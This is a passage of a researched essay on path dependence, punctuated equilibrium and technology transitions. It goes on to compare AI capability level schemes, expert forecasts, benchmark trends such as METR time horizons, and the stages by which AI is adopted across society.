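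Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset, since small subsidies do nothing after lock-in and large ones may simply drive out the leading technology. But officials know least about the alternatives early on, when supporting one is cheapest. If they back the wrong technology, they can cause the lock-in they wanted to avoid.

Staying with an older technology can also be sensible. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* compares the cost of switching with the discounted future gains. If the gains are smaller than the cost, no user has a reason to switch alone, even if everyone might have been better off had they all started with the newer technology.

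### The keyboard dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a printer who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to reduce jams. The machine jammed when its type bars, the metal arms that carry the letters, rose in quick succession. The gunmaker Remington agreed to manufacture it in 1873, but the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters by 1880. Rivals soon sold machines without type bars, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began offering QWERTY as well.

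David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed around Remington's layout. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had. Typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers, who could change their keys cheaply, adopted Remington's layout. David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s on a rival layout patented by August Dvorak, in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days.

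Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes flaws in the Navy's study of the two layouts. In that study, typing speed rose 75 percent for 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout and 28 percent for 18 typists given more training on QWERTY. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, apparently ran the experiment himself.

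A 1956 test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, gave the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists training on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out facts about Earle Strong, who ran the test. A study of 20 people can't prove that two layouts are equally good, but David needed evidence that QWERTY was clearly worse, and the Navy study was too weak to provide it.

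QWERTY also faced real competition. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many typing contests. In February 1889, a typist on a rival machine with a different layout reached 142 words a minute in a five-minute test. Popular histories attribute QWERTY's win to a single contest in Cincinnati in 1888, when the only touch typist in the country supposedly happened to use a Remington.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that the QWERTY layout was not an accident. They read about 600 documents from the Sholes partnership and analysed which letters sat next to each other inside the machine. Pairs of letters with neighbouring type bars, which could jam, come up only 146 times in the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, compared with 2,358 times if the machine had used Dvorak's layout. They also think that QWERTY has lasted because no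 rival is enough of an improvement, and that it is therefore a poor example of path dependence.

That last conclusion is too strong. A layout can solve an 1873 problem well and still shape keyboards long after the problem has gone. By Galbraith and Kay's own account, Sholes could have swapped V and J without making jams common, and V is where it is today because he didn't swap them.

In a 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that people in the dispute had mixed up. The mildest is that early events may determine which of several good options wins. The second is that people may choose an option that later proves worse, though they couldn't have known it at the time. The strongest is that a market stays with a worse option even when a better one is known and worth the cost of switching. QWERTY is good evidence for the mildest claim, but nobody has shown that it supports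 the strongest.

Railway gauges are a stronger example of path dependence. *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it. In 1846, a British royal commission accepted that the Great Western Railway's seven-foot gauge allowed faster trains, but it recommended the narrower gauge, which already had about seven times as much track. The Great Western converted its last broad-gauge line in 1892. Still, the wider gauge might not have been worth its extra building costs.

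Lock-in to a worse product has also been hard to produce in a laboratory. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. This is evidence that lock-in does not happen easily, though a few people in a laboratory can switch products without retraining or replacing equipment.

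### Long calm and short upheaval

Path dependence helps explain why an arrangement lasts. *Punctuated equilibrium* is the idea that long periods of stability end in short bursts of change. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould introduced the term in 1972 to describe the fossil record, and researchers later applied it to organisations and governments.

Connie Gersick followed eight project teams from start to finish in *Time and Transition in Work Teams* (1988). Each team adopted an approach almost immediately, kept it for about half the available time, and then dropped much of it and started afresh. This contradicted the standard stage model, in which every team settles in, argues, agrees on rules and then gets to work. The halfway point triggered the change whether a project lasted days or months. Awareness of the deadline mattered more than how much work a team had finished,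 which suggests that a date in a plan can by itself change how people work.

Elaine Romanelli and Michael Tushman tested the idea on whole companies in 1994, using the histories of 25 American minicomputer makers founded in the late 1960s. They recorded when each firm changed its strategy, its structure and the distribution of power among its managers. In most of the transformations they found, all three changed within about two years, rather than over the many years that gradual transformation would take. Small changes did not add up to large ones. Transformations often followed the arrival of a new chief executive or a major shift in the market.

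In 1997, Shona Brown and Kathleen Eisenhardt found that successful computer firms changed continuously by releasing one product after another. The study was a fair test of whether firms change mainly in occasional bursts, because the result could have gone either way, but it covers only one young and turbulent industry. A company can also change in both ways if it updates its products every year and its management once a decade.

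In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a similar pattern in government. In the 1950s, a small circle of officials, companies and members of Congress controlled US policy on nuclear power, and most people saw the technology as clean and modern. Critics who could not persuade that circle took their safety concerns to the courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress. Each success brought more press coverage and more critics. US utilities ordered their last reactors of that era in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have ended the orders.

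Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues examined yearly changes in US government budgets. They found many more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would contain, and fewer moderate ones. Their explanation is that officials, who can attend to only a few problems at once, ignore a growing problem until the pressure crosses a threshold and then catch up with a large change. Other processes can produce the same distribution, so the budgets alone do not prove this explanation. Still, the pattern fits poorly with any plan that relies on rules tightening a little with each phase.

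### Niches, regimes and the wider world

In a 2002 study of the shift from sailing ships to steamships, the Dutch researcher Frank Geels tried to explain when a stable system gives way. The *multi-level perspective* he set out there has three levels. A *regime* is the established way of doing something, including its technology, rules, skills and customers. A *niche* is a protected place where a new technology can improve before it is good enough to compete. The *landscape* is the outside conditions that nobody in the industry controls, such as wars, migration or the price of oil.

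Early steamships were too expensive to run for most ocean freight, but they were useful as harbour tugs and on rivers, where wind was unreliable. Government mail contracts then paid for ocean steamers. Mass emigration from Europe in the late 1840s created a market for faster passenger travel, and the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, favoured steam because sailing ships struggled in the Red Sea. Steamships could take advantage of these changes because they had already improved through decades of use in niche markets.

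Geels and Johan Schot argued in 2007 that transitions can take at least four paths. Which path a transition takes depends largely on how strong the outside pressure is, whether an alternative is ready when the pressure arrives, and whether that alternative competes with the regime or can be added to it.

| Pathway | What happens | Geels and Schot's example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Pressure is moderate and no alternative is ready, so established organisations change course themselves | Dutch cities moving from cesspools to sewers |
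| De-alignment and re-alignment | Strong, sudden pressure breaks up the regime, and several alternatives compete until one wins | American cities moving from horse-drawn carriages to cars |
| Technological substitution | Pressure arrives when a competitor is ready, and it takes over | British shipping moving from sail to steam |
| Reconfiguration | The regime adopts new components to solve local problems, and these gradually change the whole system | American factories moving to mass production |

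The same invention could therefore lead to different transitions depending on when the pressure came. If mass emigration had begun in 1810, shipowners would probably have met the demand with more and better sailing ships. A transition can also change path partway through if moderate pressure becomes severe.

Researchers who reject a fixed order still describe transitions in phases. In *More Evolution than Revolution* (2001), Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and Marjolein van Asselt divided a transition into four phases: predevelopment, when people experiment but little visibly changes; take-off; breakthrough, when change is rapid and widespread; and stabilisation. The Dutch government adopted their approach in its environmental plan that year. Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch (2009) also divide path dependence into three stages, in which an organisation's choices are broad at first, then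 narrow, and finally lock in.

The two camps therefore overlap more than their names suggest. Rotmans and his colleagues did not claim that every transition reaches the end, and they held that feedback drives a system from one phase to the next. Their four phases are also much easier to fit than Rostow's stages of economic growth. Almost anything that starts slowly, spreads quickly and then levels off fits them. Technical performance often does not, because it can improve in irregular steps, as Sood and Tellis showed.

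### How often does technology jump?

Thresholds can let a small difference decide the outcome. In a well-known example from 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join once a single person is rioting, one will join once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who would have joined after one rioter waits for two instead, the first person riots alone. Someone who surveyed the crowd's average willingness to riot would find almost no difference between the two cases.

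AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, partly to judge how likely one is in AI. *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020) covers nearly 40 trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. The researchers extended each past trend and calculated how far new records were ahead of it, in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 10 metres a year, a bridge 500 metres longer than expected would count as a 50-year jump.

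They found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons; the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was nearly twice the previous record; and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, cut the record crossing time from more than four days to about 16 hours. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but they could not affect the record until their range exceeded the width of the ocean. Steady progress on one measure can therefore cause a jump on another. Some opponents of a pause in AI development fear a similar build-up, in which unused computing power accumulates and then allows a sudden advance.

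The study shows that very large jumps have happened, and that most of the progress on most of the trends came without one. Its counts do not give the chance that a typical technology will jump, because the researchers asked for examples of sudden progress and their list probably contains more jumps than a random sample would. The measured size of a jump also depends on the trend they fitted to earlier data, which was sometimes sparse.

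### Can these models be wrong?

The main criticism of non-linear models is that they can explain any outcome after the event. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* uses Facebook's victory over Myspace, and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista, to show how a company that gets ahead can lock in a market. But Myspace, Yahoo and AltaVista all had users first. Their early lead would have been the obvious explanation if they had won, and now that they have lost, a defender of the model can say that the lead was too small or that the newcomer was good enough to overcome it.

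Audley Genus and Anne-Marie Coles made a similar complaint about the multi-level perspective in 2008, arguing that its case studies relied too much on successful transitions and that researchers had no consistent way to decide what counted as a regime. Geels replied in 2011 that the framework is a guide to asking good questions about complicated events and should not be expected to work mechanically. This is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it gives up much of the framework's claim to predict. Planners often cannot tell which of the four pathways a transition will follow until the pressure has arrived.

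Arthur's model is easier to defend because it predicts what would happen if the same market ran many times. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this kind of prediction in 2006. They invited more than 14,000 people to a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and randomly assigned some of them to eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Another group saw no download counts.

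Popularity was more unequal in the worlds where people could see one another's choices, and the winners differed between worlds, with one song coming first in one and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the songs people liked best without seeing others' choices rarely did very badly, and those they liked least rarely did very well. The result would have been evidence against path dependence if the same songs had won in every world, or if seeing others' choices had made no difference.

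Downloading a song takes almost no money or effort, so the experiment is weak evidence of how hard it is to leave a technology that needs factories and trained staff. Researchers also can't run a national energy system eight times and compare the results, but they can check the model's preconditions before they know the outcome. They can measure whether a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, how quickly that benefit levels off, and how difficult and expensive it would be for users to switch. If the benefit is small or switching is easy and inexpensive, Arthur's model gives no reason to expect lock-in, even if the technology has a large early lead.

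## Do AI capabilities arrive in the order that level schemes suggest?

AI systems have now gained enough abilities for researchers to compare the order in which people expected them with the order in which they arrived. Companies and engineering bodies have published several schemes that sort systems into numbered levels. The numbering suggests a sequence, but whether a scheme actually implies one depends on how it defines its levels.

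### OpenAI's ladder and DeepMind's grid

OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale on 9 July 2024, according to PYMNTS, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels:

1. *Chatbots*: AI that can hold a conversation.
2. *Reasoners*: AI that solves problems at a human level.
3. *Agents*: systems that can take actions.
4. *Innovators*: AI that can help with invention.
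5. *Organizations*: AI that can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 and thought it was close to Level 2, which it described as solving problems as well as someone with a doctorate. A Level 3 system could act on a user's behalf for several days.

OpenAI's scale does not include AGI, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could fall at Level 3, 4 or 5. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* argues that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI presented the scale as one of human-level AI.

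Each of these levels is a different kind of ability, so their order is a prediction, and taken literally it has already failed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and improve them over many rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. This is help with invention, which is Level 4, yet AI agents at the time could not reliably work alone for a day, let alone several. A defender of the scale could reply that AlphaEvolve worked only on problems where a computer can score every attempt and that a true innovator must do more, which the one-line definition of Level 4 neither confirms nor rules out.

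Google DeepMind's scheme, *Levels of AGI* (2023), avoids this problem by separating how well a system performs from how many things it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise its upper levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, counts as a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 had reached only the lowest level, "Emerging".

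Any system that reaches a higher performance level also meets the lower ones, because a score above the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. But the scheme doesn't specify the order in which systems acquire particular skills. Two general systems could both rank as Competent even if one is excellent at law and poor at spatial puzzles and the other is the reverse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that DeepMind treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". They propose five degrees of generality instead.

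### Driverless taxis came first

The best-known levels of automation are for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a person could). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. At Level 3, it does all the driving, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, no one has to take over, but the system works only under certain conditions, such as in one city or at low speed.

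SAE has denied from the start that its levels of driving automation form a timetable. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a leaflet on the first version (2014), states that they "imply no particular order of market introduction", although it also advertises "a step-wise progression through the levels". The current standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is firmer and describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are only labels. A higher level need not be better, more sophisticated or later to arrive. Manufacturers assign a system's level according to what they designed it to do, because no set of tests can establish the level.

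Automated driving systems did not reach the market in the order of their level numbers. Waymo opened its driverless taxis, a Level 4 service, to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, before Honda began leasing 100 cars with a Level 3 system for traffic jams in Japan in March 2021. Audi had announced a Level 3 system for its A8 in 2017 but never activated it for customers. SAE International also counts as Level 4 the driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed courses at airports for decades.

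According to the standard, this happens because each level combines two questions into one number for simplicity: who does the driving, and under what conditions. A Level 4 shuttle on a closed track is an easier engineering problem than a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather. A taxi company can also choose the streets it serves and operate without a driver, while the maker of a Level 3 car has to get a distracted person to take the wheel in time.

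### The order experts expected

AI researchers have also predicted the order of much more specific abilities. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016. Random subsets of respondents estimated when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. The table compares the median forecasts for five milestones with the first plausible achievement of each.

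| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | July 2019: the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No clear success by the end of 2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021: OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | March 2023: OpenAI reported a top grade for GPT-4 on the Advanced Placement US History exam |
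| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | November 2025: DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of items, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (*D*), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

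τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

A tau of 1 means that the rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. The five milestones form ten pairs. Researchers expected laundry before Python, essays and the Putnam, but it came after all three, so three pairs are reversed and seven agree. Tau is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If a robot had met the laundry standard in 2024, tau would be 0.6.

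Neither figure is strong evidence. A random shuffle of five items gives a tau of 0.4 or more about 24 percent of the time, and these five are in the table because their dates are reasonably clear. The example does show the difference between errors in timing and errors in order. The forecast for the Putnam was wrong by about 24 years, yet the Putnam came last among the four milestones that AI had reached, as expected. The laundry forecast was wrong by only a few years at first, but it put the task in the wrong place in the order.

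Levermore (2023) went through all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that AI had publicly reached ten of them, so the experts' ordering can be tested on the full list. Pairing each of those ten with each of the 22 others gives 220 pairs. The experts had expected the achieved milestone first in 105 pairs and second in 57, and had given both milestones the same date in the other 58. Excluding ties, they had 65 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the same scale as tau, that is (105 − 57)/162, or about 0.3.

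Levermore also used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and what happened (0 is perfect, and answering "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25). The experts scored 0.21. When he shuffled their forecasts randomly among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. He shuffled them only once, but this result and the count of pairs both indicate that the experts knew something about the order and got a good deal of it wrong.

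Six tasks account for 54 of the 57 reversals. The experts had forecast ten years for all six: making a video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining a game-playing program's moves, and answering two kinds of open question. AI had not met several milestones they expected sooner, including folding laundry and beating the best players at Angry Birds. Four of the six tasks can be done by a language model, so much of the disorder probably comes from one development that the experts did not foresee. The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned in 1988 that it would be easier to give machines adult reasoning than a small child's skills of perception and movement.

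These counts depend on Levermore's judgement, and his 90 percent range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. He could count only what companies had made public, whereas the survey had asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it tried.

Forecasts of the final milestone were stable for years and then moved suddenly. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task by about 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports 2060 for a similar question asked in late 2019. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024) reports a date 13 years earlier than in a survey held just a year before.

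### Research mathematics and simple games

In 2026, AI systems were solving research-level mathematics problems but failing at games that untrained people could finish. The problems came from FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The benchmark's hardest problems are in Tier 4. The games came from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. People can solve all of these games, even though players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

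| Date | FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | ARC-AGI-3, best score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | Not yet released |
| January 2026 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Not yet released |
| March 2026 | | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and tracks what has happened. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports 62.7 percent with its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. Whether AI had "solved" these games in September therefore depends on whether those features count as part of the system. They probably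 should for someone who plans to use the model, but a comparison between models needs the standard harness.

The percentages in the two columns don't measure the same thing. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a system makes with the number people need, so a system that finishes a game with many extra moves scores very low. The mathematics scores are not all fully comparable either. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra's score, which QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), is on the corrected set.

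Even so, these differences do not fully explain the large contrast in the spring. The mathematics scores in March did not mean that AI could handle an unfamiliar children's game, and a planner who concluded from the game scores that this weakness would last for years would have been proved wrong by September.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of unevenness across the whole range of human thinking. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test divides intelligence into ten areas worth ten points each, and a score of 100 would mean AGI. The division is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of results on human ability tests.

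| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled, but three of the ten areas did not improve. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story. Children can remember the gist of a story years before they learn calculus, so a level scheme based on human development would place this kind of memory before advanced mathematics.

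The total can also be misleading. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory would score 90, but might still forget what its employer told it the day before. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a system can fail this definition of AGI however strong it is in other areas, because the definition requires parity in every area.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight abilities equally and to use humans as the yardstick. They deliberately test underlying abilities, because a system can pass broader tasks with workarounds. For example, a company can give its model a file for keeping notes, which works well enough for many jobs. Testing underlying abilities is reasonable for a definition of human-like intelligence, but it makes the score a poor guide to what a system can do at work. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts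 automation.

The scores are also from 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since, but the idea of a profile is less dated. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes DeepMind's levels as a first step and proposes its own list of human cognitive abilities. It argues that earlier tests omit some of these abilities and lack robust comparisons with people.

### The regular part

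Progress looks much more orderly when researchers put many tasks on a single scale. The evaluation group METR scales tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It defines a model's *time horizon* as the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to one half. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

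Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's horizons as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is about 7.5 doublings, or one roughly every 4.7 months.

METR's doubling times vary with the period they cover. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave about 196 days for the period since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. By November 2026 the figure was about 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The differences matter to anyone setting dates, because going from tasks of a working week to tasks of a working month takes about two doublings, which is a little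 over seven months at the latest rate and more than 14 at the original one.

Part of the regularity in AI time horizons may come from how they are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

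METR also ran out of difficult tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection, which left few that could show the limit of its ability, and METR's estimate of its horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In response, it used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks in the new collection that take a person about a week.

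Models did worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two results from MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that companies train models by trial and reward. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

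In July 2025 METR compared nine benchmarks and found time horizons more than 100 times longer in some fields than in others. Models did far better at programming and scientific questions than at operating a computer through its screen. If two fields improved at the same rate, the weaker one would follow after a fixed delay, and a planner could predict the order. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months the delay would be about 27 months. But self-driving improved more slowly than most of the other fields.

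Results from real workplaces may differ again. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to measure the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend would imply. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the task length but would not by itself slow its growth. However, the data cover only four months at one company, and the slowdown may be temporary.

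Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using a statistical model that estimates each test's difficulty and each AI system's ability, so it can score a new system that was never run on the older tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024, after a clear acceleration that spring.

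That trend may also be accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The estimate draws partly on models that Anthropic had not released, so people who follow only public models could miss part of the change.

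An overall capability score can rise steadily whatever order the skills arrive in. Suppose that AI masters ten skills, one each year, and gains ten points for each. The total rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 in all 3,628,800 possible orders. Someone who knows that the total will be 60 after six years still doesn't know whether AI will by then be able to discover software flaws or fold a shirt. Planners who need to know about one of those skills have to test for it directly.

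## Does AI pass from invention to use to social change in order?

A test can show that an AI system has a skill, but not how soon hospitals, law firms or factories will use it. Two recent accounts treat the speed of adoption as a separate question and divide the route from laboratory to society into stages.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the better known of the two, is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly.

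### Why use lags behind capability

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, from a World Bank conference, split the process into four stages, each with its own measure and limits on speed.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much the product helps people | A capable model may not be reliable |
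| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A capable model can still be unreliable on long jobs because errors accumulate. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole job without an error only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Prospect mentions two of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples: hospital tools that predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in real use, and self-driving cars, which developers had to prepare for many unusual situations.

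Jobs can also continue after AI takes over tasks within them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists have some identified skill that AI lacks.

The four stages do not form a strict sequence. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from text on the internet and now has to learn from use, so slow adoption also slows invention. Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model includes the same kind of feedback loop.

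In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, a capability exists, but probably only inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* comes when people build it into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when AI has large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

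In this account, laws, regulators or the developer's own strategy may keep a capability out of general use, and productivity gains may then take decades, as they did with electricity. But Sarma and colleagues warn against counting on such delays. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, and sufficiently capable AI might shorten the stages by helping with its own deployment. For example, a system that could rewrite a bank's old software, train its staff and draft its regulatory paperwork would remove much of the work that slows adoption, although AI could not make a five-year medical trial finish in a month.

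Narayanan and Kapoor think the main barriers are outside the technology, so better AI will not remove them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the consequences of not modernising it are obvious. The disagreement is about how much of the delay is work that AI could do itself.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The reasoning is fair, because past delays are good evidence of how organisations respond to new tools but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a tool that can do much of the reorganising.

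### The electric factory

The standard historical example is the electrification of American factories. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, as History News Network recounts, but in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity driving US factory machinery, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. David (1990) estimates that electricity needed roughly another two decades to reach 50 percent, and remarks that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

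In the usual explanation, a single large steam engine turned the shafts and belts that drove every machine in a factory, so owners built the factory on several floors around it. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the shafts, belts and layout, and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the rest, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same equipment and labour.

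Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to get those gains. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, mains power later became cheaper and more reliable, new limits on immigration made workers more expensive, and manufacturing productivity soared in the 1920s. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that electricity's share of manufacturing power rose from 10 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 1930. In its records of individual North Carolina plants, the plants that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

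Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge the idea that reorganisation caused the long delay. Using data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, they compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, both near hydroelectric plants and far from them. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, where electricity was cheap, the industries that needed a lot of power were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, being near a plant was associated with a 10 percent faster rise in productivity for an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use than for one at the 25th.

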